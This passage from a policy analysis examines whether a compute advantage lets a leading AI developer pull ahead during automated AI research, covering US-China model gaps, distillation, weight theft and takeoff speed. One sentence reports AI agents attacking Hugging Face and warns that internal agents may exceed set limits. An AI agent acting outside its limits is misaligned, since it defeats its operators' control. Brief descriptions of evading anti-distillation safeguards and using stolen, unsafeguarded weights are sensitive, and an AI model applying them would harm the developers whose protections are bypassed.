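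Much of this estimate rests on judgment. Without the first upward adjustment, for instance, it would fall below 1. Davidson and Houlden therefore use a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60 percent chance that progress initially accelerates.

Their formula for r is λα/β, which equals λ/β when α (alpha) is 1. The added term, α, accounts for the loss when extra AI researchers have to share a fixed amount of compute for experiments. Their central values of 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β give an r of 1.2, and each doubling of software then takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before. With the same λ and α, each doubling would take 14 percent less time than the one before if r were 3.6, and 37 percent more if r were 0.4.

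Acceleration also can't last forever, since no software could get expert performance out of a pocket calculator. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily as software approaches a limit, which they place 6 to 16 factors of ten above the software that first automates AI research. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress then slows. They still see about a 60 percent chance that software alone compresses more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it compresses more than ten. Most of the speed comes from the initial jump when AI takes over the research, which they guess would make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They describe their analysis as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

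Later estimates are no more conclusive. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) looks mainly at how quickly the compute needed to run trained models falls, since that determines how many AI researchers a given number of chips can support. The central estimate of r is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The earlier central estimates Tadepalli collects range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Tadepalli also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, and both conditions hold in 49 percent of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, because the data are too poor. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

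Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic engineers said that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. If that whole gain came with those 16 points, each point added about 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think four times is very likely an overestimate, so by this measure AI was not yet improving research productivity enough to sustain the acceleration. They also think the effect of each point is growing, and an average over more than a year would hide a recent rise.

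### What a smaller stock of chips costs

The dispute over r has little bearing on how much a shortage of chips slows the follower. Suppose the leader and follower start with equal software, keep the chips they have and copy nothing from each other, and the follower has 1/x of the leader's compute. At any given level of software, their growth equations differ only in C, so the follower's growth rate is the leader's divided by x^λ. The follower therefore goes through the same stages as the leader but takes x^λ times as long over each one.

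If x = 7, roughly the American lead over China in total compute, and λ = 0.5, the leader progresses about 2.65 times as fast as the follower (the square root of 7). Work that takes the leader 12 months therefore takes the follower about 32. When the leader finishes, the follower is where the leader was after four and a half months. This illustrates the equation and is not a forecast, because real rivals would add chips and copy each other during those months.

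The next table repeats the calculation for several of the compute ratios from the previous section.

| Leader's compute advantage | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (OpenAI against everything China can use) | 14 months | 15 months | 17 months |
| 2.2 times (OpenAI against two-thirds of it) | 15 months | 18 months | 23 months |
| 4.4 times (OpenAI against one-third of it) | 19 months | 25 months | 39 months |
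| 7 times (the two countries) | 22 months | 32 months | 57 months |

*Time the follower needs for what the leader does in 12 months, with equal starting software, fixed chips and no copying.*

If China pools its chips and America does not, the follower falls three to eleven months behind over the leader's first year. In the earlier example, where customers take half of OpenAI's compute, the follower falls only about two weeks behind at λ = 0.5.

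The result also depends heavily on λ. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 but say they are not aware of good evidence for any value. They also apply it in two different ways. In the main simulation, diminishing returns apply to all research effort, including experiments, so a sevenfold compute advantage makes the leader 3.2 times as fast. When they estimate the initial jump, diminishing returns apply only to researchers working in parallel, not to experiments, so the same advantage makes the leader 4.7 times as fast.

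Under the second formula, the leader also gains more by using its chips to make AI researchers think faster, if it can, than by running more of them. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times faster, while having the same number think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times faster. Faster researchers can get through a series of experiments sooner when each design depends on the previous result, which adding researchers in parallel cannot do.

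### Experiments as a bottleneck

The number of AI researchers could grow much faster than the supply of chips for testing their ideas. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a 25-fold speed-up already accounts for this constraint. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is an 8-fold speed-up if AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies thinking 30 times as fast, which is 900 times the labor. The two estimates are closer than they look, because the AI Futures Project assumes that every AI worker matches the best human researchers, whereas Davidson and Houlden assume only that each matches the person it replaces.

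Both numbers rest mainly on what researchers expect. Five of them said that AI of the kind Davidson and Houlden describe would make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times faster. Researchers consulted for *AI 2027* estimated that having only a tenth of their compute would slow them down by about 40 percent. That suggests people can work around a shortage of chips quite well by choosing experiments carefully or running smaller ones, which helps explain why today's followers can stay close. After automation, the same cut would also remove nine-tenths of the AI researchers, so the follower would have fewer of them to plan around the shortage.

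The AI Futures Project also points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labor. Budgets are informative because, as Cunningham and colleagues explain, an efficient laboratory spends on each input in proportion to what it adds. Taken literally, a budget with one-seventh for labor would imply that 1,000 times the talent makes research less than three times as fast, a far tighter bottleneck than the AI Futures Project estimates. But AI companies use much of their compute to serve customers, so the ratio probably understates labor's value in research.

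Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the compute bottleneck from laboratories' past behavior. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If laboratories responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes, and abundant AI labor could make up for scarce experiments. If the mix hardly changed, research probably needs both in fairly fixed proportions. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. Above 1, labor can replace compute well enough to make a software explosion plausible. Below 1, extra AI researchers eventually run out of useful work, and the loop stalls unless ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

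The two versions of the estimate gave opposite results. The basic version gave an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1. The second version counted only experiments close in size to the laboratory's largest models, and these experiments become more expensive as the models grow. It gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers doesn't help without more experiments.

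Neither result is strong evidence. Both rely on only 27 observations, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. The second version controls for training compute, which was almost certain to explain most of the variation. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs, nearly the reverse of the assumed split. A wrong ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The basic result is also less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest. When they calculated compute prices differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold of 1.

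Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment that suggests a different limit. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labor for each 1 percent improvement. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run on one narrow task, but if automated researchers exhaust their ideas that quickly, a laboratory gains little by running more of them, and its extra chips are more useful for experiments or larger models.

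A tighter bottleneck slows takeoff for everyone, but it does not cancel the leader's relative advantage. A follower with a seventh of the chips has a seventh of the AI researchers and, if it divides its compute in the same way, runs a seventh of the experiments. Its research effort is therefore a seventh of the leader's, whether researchers or experiments are scarce. If experiments are so limiting that the leader needs 36 months instead of 12, then at λ = 0.5 the follower needs about 95 instead of 32. The follower still takes 2.65 times as long, but the gap between their finishing dates grows from 20 months to almost five years. So even if limited compute prevents an explosive takeoff, that alone is no reason to think a compute lead is worthless. This comparison assumes that neither side builds more chips, which is much less reasonable over so many years.

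In Whitfill and Wu's second version, algorithmic progress depends on how many experiments a laboratory can run near the size of its own largest models. A follower that trains its models with a seventh of the leader's compute can run as many of these experiments as the leader. If they are the bottleneck, the follower's algorithms could improve almost as fast as the leader's. The follower's models would still be smaller, so the leader would have more capable AI at any given level of software.

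Small models may also benefit less from new algorithms. Research cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that algorithmic progress made the main phase of training about 2.5 times more efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme version in which better algorithms eventually stop helping a laboratory that cannot train larger models, and the highest capability it can reach rises with the square of its training compute. A leader with seven times the compute could then reach a capability 49 times as high on that scale. If anything like this holds, the simple slowdown formula understates the advantage of a compute lead.

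### Where the calculation fails

The calculation assumes that AI does all the research. As long as some tasks still need people, extra chips can add little. Tadepalli divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can do, and assumes that progress on one task is a poor substitute for progress on another. At Tadepalli's central value for how well tasks substitute for each other, AI that can do half the tasks can raise a laboratory's research capacity to at most six times what its people could manage alone, however many chips it runs on. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit rises to about 370 times.

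Suppose AI can do half the tasks, and the follower's chips already supply ten times as much labor as its human staff. Giving the follower seven times as many chips would raise its research capacity by only 25 percent, while doubling its human staff would raise it by 71 percent. A country with more good researchers could then keep up with one that had far more compute. This could happen after coding is automated but before research is.

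That period could be short. Tadepalli estimates that each time the length of tasks AI can complete doubles, AI takes over about 60 percent of the work that still needs humans. At the pace METR measured from 2023 to 2025, three doublings take about 13 months and would reduce the human share from 50 percent to about 3 percent. The estimate relies on 96 test tasks and assumes that a task's difficulty for AI depends only on how long it takes a person. But choosing a research direction may take an experienced scientist an afternoon and still be among the last things AI learns to do well. Tadepalli also leaves out compute for experiments, so extra chips are probably worth more in this period than the example suggests.

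AI might also speed up some kinds of research and barely affect others. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be better at work whose results a computer can check quickly, such as making a trained model cheaper to run, than at designing new model architectures. If two processes each make up half the cost of training and AI can improve only one, even eliminating that process's cost would only double overall efficiency. The leader would make its gains early and then stall, giving the follower time to reach the same point.

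The assumption of equal starting software is also unrealistic. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that in the spring of 2026 only Anthropic's engineers could use its best model, Mythos, for ordinary coding. Engineers at Google DeepMind preferred Claude to Google's own tools, and several reportedly threatened to leave if they had to switch. Google had far more chips than Anthropic, so the company with more compute was behind in software.

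In the growth equation, better software is valuable mainly as a head start. With λ at 0.5 and r at 1.2, software ten times as good makes further progress only about 20 percent faster, because most of the gain from a larger workforce goes into solving harder problems. Seven times the compute makes progress 165 percent faster. If a follower with a seventh of the leader's compute starts behind by six months of work at the leader's speed, it needs about 16 months to reach the leader's starting point. To finish at the same time as a leader that takes 12 months, the follower would have to begin with seven and a half months of the leader's work already done. Stealing the leader's model or being first to an important idea could provide that head start.

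A new training method that needs very little compute would change the value of a compute lead more than any other idea. The human brain gives some reason to think such a method is possible. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate that a brain performs about 10^24 calculations while learning over a lifetime, and they assume that training an AI able to automate AI research will take about 10^28, roughly 10,000 times as many. A laboratory that closed even part of that gap could train powerful models on a modest number of chips.

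A shortage of chips might make the follower more likely to look for such a method. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories may have found algorithms suited to large machines because they kept getting larger machines. A laboratory that didn't expect larger machines would have more reason to make small training runs work well, as academic groups already do to some extent. The follower would still have fewer AI researchers looking for the method and fewer chips on which to test it. If the leader learned the method, it could use it to run far more AI researchers than the follower.

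## How followers copy, and what the compute lead has bought so far

A follower does not have to repeat all of the leader's research. It can read published papers, hire people who did the work, train on the outputs of the leader's models, or steal secrets and finished models. Chinese laboratories have stayed roughly half a year behind American ones despite having far less compute. If they stayed that close mainly by copying, the compute lead will matter more once copying gets harder, but it may not if they relied mainly on good engineering.

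### The measured gap

American companies have built every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since then, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that the index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks on one scale.

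The gap grows while Chinese laboratories work on their next models and shrinks when they release them. Between July and December 2025, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek released four flagship models that all scored about 145, while the best American score rose from 147 to 154. By December, the best Chinese models scored about the same as American models from April.

Government evaluators get similar numbers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. According to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a joint American and British assessment put Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, about six months behind in cyber capabilities. In *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, tomwong001 reads a lag of six to nine months from a chart where DeepSeek V4 Pro is the best Chinese model.

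Stanford University's AI Index gives a gap that sounds much smaller. MeriTalk reports that the top American model led by 2.7 percent in March 2026. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, gives 17 percent for 2023. These figures come from Arena, where users choose which of two models' answers they prefer. According to Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the leading Chinese model had 1,464.

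A percentage of an Arena score means little, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. By the usual formula for such ratings, a difference of 39 points means users would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Many of their requests probably don't need a frontier model. Two models could be equally good at drafting an email even if only one can do a week of research engineering.

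Even two broad indexes can give different estimates of how far behind a model is. Scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. Agent tasks and short coding problems, both strengths of K3, make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. K3 was much weaker on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it scored below an American model released seven months earlier.

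Nearly all these figures measure how long ago the American frontier was where the best Chinese model is now. The time lead, which is how long Chinese models will take to reach the current American frontier, can be longer. By extending the trends, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would need about nine to 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to selected partners in April 2026.

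Release dates can also understate the lead. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview by February 24, six weeks before its partners did. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead because American companies often hold back their best models while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

The measured lag also depends on the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts models whose weights anyone can download, many of them Chinese, four months behind the closed frontier since January 2026. The method described in *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* counts an open model as level with an older closed model unless the closed model is significantly better. A stricter rule, based on the open model's central score, would make the lag six months.

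The gap between American and Chinese models seems to have widened since the summer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate of up to nine months, compared with three to six in September. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of that difference comes from new tests on which Chinese models do worse. Epoch AI put an earlier pair, GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, six to seven months apart. Looking back at public releases, six to nine months is a reasonable estimate of the lag as of December 2026.

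### From sixteen times the compute to six months

The Institute for Progress has tried to separate the effect of compute from the effect of copying. It started from a 16-fold American advantage in compute and used the historical relationship between compute and capability to convert this into a lead of about 13 months. ChinaTalk explains that the 16-fold figure compares the two countries' leading laboratories, including the compute that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. It is therefore much larger than the ratio between the national totals.

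The actual lead is about half that. The institute examined whether distillation could explain the difference, using evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments in training small models on R1's outputs. It estimated that distillation recovers about 6.5 months, leaving a gap of 6.5 months. According to 80,000 Hours, that gain is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

These figures fit a rule that each doubling of compute adds 3.25 months to the lead. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, or 13 months, and four times the chips is two doublings, or 6.5 months. If the American laboratories had only eight times the compute, the predicted lead would be just under ten months, and distillation would have to shorten it by about three. If they had 32 times the compute, distillation would have to shorten the lead by almost ten months. A compute estimate could quite possibly be off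 by a factor of two, so the claim that distillation closes half the gap is much less certain than it sounds.

The conversion into months also depends on what Chinese laboratories know. Having 16 times the compute equals 13 months of progress only if each year of progress at the frontier is equivalent to a 13-fold increase in compute. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, so better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of about three. The 13-month figure therefore applies to a Chinese laboratory that has fewer chips but learns of new algorithms as soon as American laboratories do.

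If a follower's algorithms are instead as old as its models, then matching an earlier American model takes as much compute as the Americans had at the time. With American compute growing fourfold a year, a laboratory with a sixteenth as much would be two years behind. The 13-month estimate is shorter than that, so it may already include a great deal of copying through papers, staff and gossip.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) claims that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the loopholes in its chip controls and disrupting distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both policies, but the range is plausible if the institute's figures are roughly right. But if China pooled two-thirds of its compute and competed with a single American company, its project would be less than four months behind under the 3.25-month rule, even without distillation.

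### The case for Chinese engineering

Chinese companies and officials deny that distillation explains the companies' success. Heffernan reports that China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded. Moonshot has said that Kimi K3 improved because of original changes to its architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's AI industry focuses more on model efficiency, adoption and bringing AI into the physical world, partly because it has limited access to compute and capital.

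There is good evidence that Chinese laboratories do original work on efficiency. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says they lead the world in research on making models more efficient, and gives the example of DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. In November 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion.

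Models trained with far more compute are also sometimes only slightly better. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, GPT-5 took about 16 times as much compute to train as Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released three months later, but it scored only five points higher on Epoch's index. Grok 4 took about 120 times as much compute as Kimi and scored only two points higher. These comparisons show that Moonshot used its chips well, but not why, since distillation and good engineering would both produce a strong model from little compute.

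Efficient engineering can close the gap only if it helps China more than America, and DeepSeek's published methods work on American chips too. Epoch AI doubts that laboratories with little compute discover new methods faster, because testing whether an algorithm works at scale takes a lot of compute. OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute, produced the modern language model, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size, and the first reasoning models. A shortage of chips may encourage risky ideas, but Epoch AI thinks the Americans have the overall advantage in discovery.

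So far the compute lead has affected how many people can use a model more clearly than how good the model is. In 2025, days after releasing Kimi K2, Moonshot admitted that its service was very slow. DeepSeek delayed a model to avoid similar trouble, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that a year later, after launching K3, Moonshot neared its server limit and paused new subscriptions. A laboratory that can't run enough copies of a model to serve its customers will also have trouble running enough copies to work as researchers.

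### Papers, open models and people

Reading a paper takes fewer resources than any other way of copying. The follower learns that an idea works and at least part of how to use it, but it still has to train a model. Epoch AI notes that academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published limited information. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several laboratories produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute.

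Sometimes a follower only needs to know that a result is possible. A laboratory that has seen a rival's reasoning model can put its best people on the problem without worrying that they are wasting their time. After working out the method, it may still need about three months for a new training run, while the leader keeps improving. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so access to American ideas has not removed their need to do research.

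Open weights save more compute, because the user gets a finished model and only has to run or adapt it. But the leading American laboratories keep their best models closed, while most leading Chinese ones have released theirs openly. American researchers can study the Chinese models, so open weights help the leader as well. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models private too.

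The follower can also save money by buying later. American laboratories pay high prices for new training data and for reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model practices and receives a score. According to ChinaTalk, suppliers often sell the same products to more buyers at much lower prices a few months later. The follower needs as much compute to train on them, but it can spend the savings on chips.

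Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, including which promising ideas failed. A new hire who can rule out nine of ten experiments saves the employer the compute for those nine. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does after adjusting for living costs, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* warns that the Trump administration could lose this advantage by pushing Chinese researchers out of the country.

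### Distillation

Distillation saves compute because imitating a good solution takes much less of it than finding one. Frontier laboratories rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies use more than half of their computing resources on such methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can give the finished model similar problems and train on its answers, without having to run the failed attempts.

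In one DeepSeek experiment, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. This kind of imitation takes little compute. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, are enough to distill R1. By a standard rule of thumb, training a model with 32 billion parameters on that much text takes about 8 × 10^20 calculations, one five-thousandth of what DeepSeek used to train R1. Two dozen H100 chips could do that training in about a day.

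But the follower needs a large model to start with. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent, while the distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 and the one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9. Distilled models may also do well on popular benchmarks but poorly elsewhere, especially on tests of factual knowledge. And copying answers doesn't teach a model to work in every kind of environment, so the follower still needs to do its own reinforcement learning. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold over a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. This agrees with the Institute for Progress's estimate of a factor of four, although both estimates draw on the R1 experiments.

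Chinese laboratories appear to distill on a very large scale. Anthropic says five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Alibaba accounted for 151 million of these and concentrated on software engineering and long tasks. The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* describes a White House memo alleging that foreign actors used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Epoch AI estimates that an earlier campaign by MiniMax could have yielded 100 billion tokens, 25 times the number needed to distill R1.

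American companies have since made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and look for patterns of use that suggest copying. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers collect 90 to 99 percent less data as a result. These measures might cost the company 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. OpenAI reports that its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent.

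These figures come from the companies themselves. ChinaTalk describes several ways around the defenses. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell their customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Coding is particularly hard to protect because the customer's computer carries out many of the model's actions. A distiller can record each file the model edits and each test it runs, then check whether the code works.

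In ChinaTalk's view, China has copied more in coding than in any other area and is closest to the American frontier there. That would matter a good deal for automated research, much of which is software work. But Gradient Flow reports a large American advantage in coding agents, with no sign that it is shrinking.

The new safeguards offer a partial test of how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the safeguards were partly responsible, according to The Business Times. The safeguards have also slowed Moonshot. At the same time, China seems to have fallen further behind.

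One would expect this if distillation were worth several months. But the restriction on foreign cloud computing, which took effect on November 19, could also cause delays. Chan told Lin that the two measures affect different stages of training. Less distillation hurts post-training, which refines a model's skills and supports frequent smaller releases, while less compute hurts the large pretraining runs behind each new flagship. If he is right, Z.ai's and Moonshot's smaller updates should suffer first, and flagship models should suffer most in 2027, when the loss of foreign compute has had time to affect pretraining.

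Distillation has limits even when it works. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven reports that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, but also thought that copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would not let ByteDance pull ahead.

### Stolen secrets and stolen models

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) lists industrial espionage, along with distillation and access to chips, among the ways Chinese developers try to overcome their shortage of compute. ChinaTalk also mentions the theft of secrets and weights but does not estimate how many months either is worth. Theft is much harder to measure than distillation because a company may not know its secrets have been stolen.

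Stealing a research secret, such as a training recipe or a list of failed experiments, helps the thief much as hiring a researcher from the same lab would. It saves the compute needed to discover the same thing. The thief still has to train a model to benefit, so the advantage arrives months later and depends on how many chips the thief has. If a leader and a follower both know a method that makes training four times as efficient, the ratio of their compute stays the same.

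Stolen weights are ready to use. Mythos is rumored to have ten trillion parameters, according to scaling01. Stored at one byte each, they would take up ten terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. In 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 drives of training data. Physically moving a stolen model would be easy once someone had got it out of the company's systems, which is the hard part.

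Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without safeguards and see all of its reasoning, which would make it a far better source for distillation than Claude is through a customer account. The thief could also adapt the model with fairly little compute. To keep improving it, the thief would need training code, data and practice environments, which the weights don't contain. A model capable of AI research could help rebuild them.

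Running the stolen model takes much more hardware than storing it. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a ten-terabyte model would need about 125 of them to hold one copy. That copy could serve many users at once, but running hundreds of thousands of AI researchers would still take a large share of a laboratory's chips. A company with more chips could run more researchers on the same model and test more of their ideas.

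Theft would therefore give the follower equal capability only until the leader finished something better. If a Chinese project stole everything OpenAI had on one day, but OpenAI had 2.2 times as much compute, the project would then start to fall behind. By the earlier calculation, if λ is 0.5, it would need about 18 months to make the progress OpenAI made in the next 12.

### Whether the leaks dry up after onset

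Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, told TIME that compute is "arguably the single biggest driver of AI progress". He expects leaks to dry up once AI does the research, which would make the leader's extra compute matter more. The main reasons to expect fewer leaks are that the leader could keep its best models to itself, fewer people would need to know how they work, and AI could help secure the company's computers.

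Keeping models private would cut off distillation almost completely. Once a model can do the work of AI researchers, its owner may gain more by using it internally than by selling access, particularly if chips are scarce. Anthropic at first gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, and in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to the company's most advanced models, according to the American Action Forum. ChinaTalk argues that if distillation and similar copying save China six months, and American companies hold their models back for six months longer, Chinese laboratories lose about six months of new material to copy. The gap between the two countries' released models could then stay about the same while the gap between their best models grew.

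This secrecy would cost the leader income, and the loss would be harder to bear the longer takeoff lasted. The leader could still sell weaker versions of its models, as scaling01 believes Anthropic did with Fable 5, but the follower could distill those.

Fewer people would also know the important secrets. Today, thousands of employees may understand parts of a new training method, and some of them will eventually work for a competitor. If AI systems made most of the discoveries, a company could share some details with only a few dozen people and keep the rest in its internal records. Competitors would then learn less from gossip, poaching and human spies.

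But much of the company's knowledge might still be in one place, because an AI researcher trained on its code and experiments could contain more of its methods than any employee knows. Stealing that model would be worth more than hiring a dozen people, especially if the thief could query thousands of copies. The follower's own AI researchers could also try to work out a method from a product's behavior or a few leaked details, much as academics did with AlphaFold 2, but they would need compute to test their guesses.

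AI is already improving computer security. Anthropic says that with Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A leader that gets such a model first can find and fix weaknesses before its rivals can exploit them. With a six-month lead, it could also check its systems with a much better model than any the attackers have.

The attackers have advantages too. They need only one weakness that the defenders missed, in the company's software, its suppliers' hardware or the behavior of an employee. Their AI is also getting better. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, compared with 83.8 for Mythos 5. Noahpinion cautions that nobody has independently verified the result and that it covers only one part of hacking. An automated laboratory would also have to trust its own AI agents, and after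 a swarm of agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, no laboratory can assume that the systems inside its network will stay within the limits it sets.

The follower would also have more reason to steal models as the other routes closed. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter export controls strengthen China's drive to acquire AI capabilities by deepening its dependence on foreign resources. Blocking distillation could have a similar effect, because a state that can no longer buy access to a frontier model through proxies may assign more of its best hackers to stealing one.

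Kokotajlo is probably right about the everyday leaks. Companies have already shown that they can restrict access to their models, and automation would give them the motive and the means to share their methods with fewer people. His argument is much weaker for the theft of weights, because stolen weights become more valuable as models improve, and a single theft can undo months of secrecy. If distillation and poaching stopped but China stole everything once a year, a project with 1/2.2 of the leader's compute would fall about four months behind before each theft and then catch up. With a seventh of the leader's compute, it would fall seven and a half months behind. Both figures use λ = 0.5 and assume that the follower can use the stolen model immediately.

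## How the speed of takeoff changes the value of a lead

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a slow takeoff. A slow takeoff would seem to favor the follower, which would have years rather than months to copy the leader, but he argued that a smaller lead would be enough. He started from a forecast by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, with progress spread over many competitors. Even in that world, Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single project would become able to take over.

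Kokotajlo's evidence came from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought Germany in 1939 could have defeated the whole world of 1910. He concluded that a 30-year lead would often have been decisive in the industrial era, though no country ever got that far ahead. If progress becomes ten times as fast, three years bring as much change as 30 did before. At 100 times the speed, the same change takes less than four months. Leads between four months and three years are fairly common in technology.

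Kokotajlo did not expect leaks to speed up as much as research, because spies would still need time to work their way into an organization and employees would need time to change sides. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. If research moved ten times faster than it does now, a four-year delay would equal 40 years of progress at today's pace.

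One critic questioned the historical comparison, arguing that the German army of 1939 would soon have run out of fuel because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied it. The United States also had roughly a 30-year advantage in weapons when it invaded Afghanistan, but the war was a political defeat. So 30 years is at best a rough guide to how large a decisive lead has to be.

### Leads in time and leads in ideas

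Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which his critics had missed. He had treated a lead in time as if it were a lead in ideas that only the leader knows. When everyone finds ideas ten times as fast, a three-year lead requires ten times as many secret ideas.

Kokotajlo compared the rivals to two identical cars that join a highway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This describes two projects that rely entirely on their own research. He then supposed that the leader finds only 10 percent of its new ideas itself and gets the rest from public work. In the analogy, a strong wind now supplies most of the acceleration and pushes both cars at once.

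Suppose, for illustration, that each project gains 100 ideas a year and the leader is 100 ideas, or one year, ahead. The leader's research then becomes ten times as fast. The follower will get the same speedup once it has as many ideas as the leader has now.

If all research is private, the follower needs a year to gain those 100 ideas. The leader gains 1,000 in that year, so it is 1,000 ideas ahead. The follower can now gain 1,000 ideas a year too, which means it is still one year behind.

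If 90 percent of ideas are public, and public research speeds up when the leader's does, the follower gets 900 public ideas a year plus ten of its own. It takes 40 days to gain the 100 ideas it lacked at the start. By then the leader is 110 ideas ahead, slightly more than at the start, but its time lead has fallen from a year to 40 days.

A 30-year lead at the old pace would be 3,000 ideas. A project that starts three years ahead and does all its research in private gets 3,000 ideas ahead while its time lead stays at three years. If 90 percent of ideas are public, the same project gets only about 330 ideas ahead. Kokotajlo concluded that in such a world, keeping a three-year lead through takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century. He withdrew the original argument but still thought a short time lead could be decisive if someone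 managed to keep it.

### Why a state could pull ahead more easily than a company

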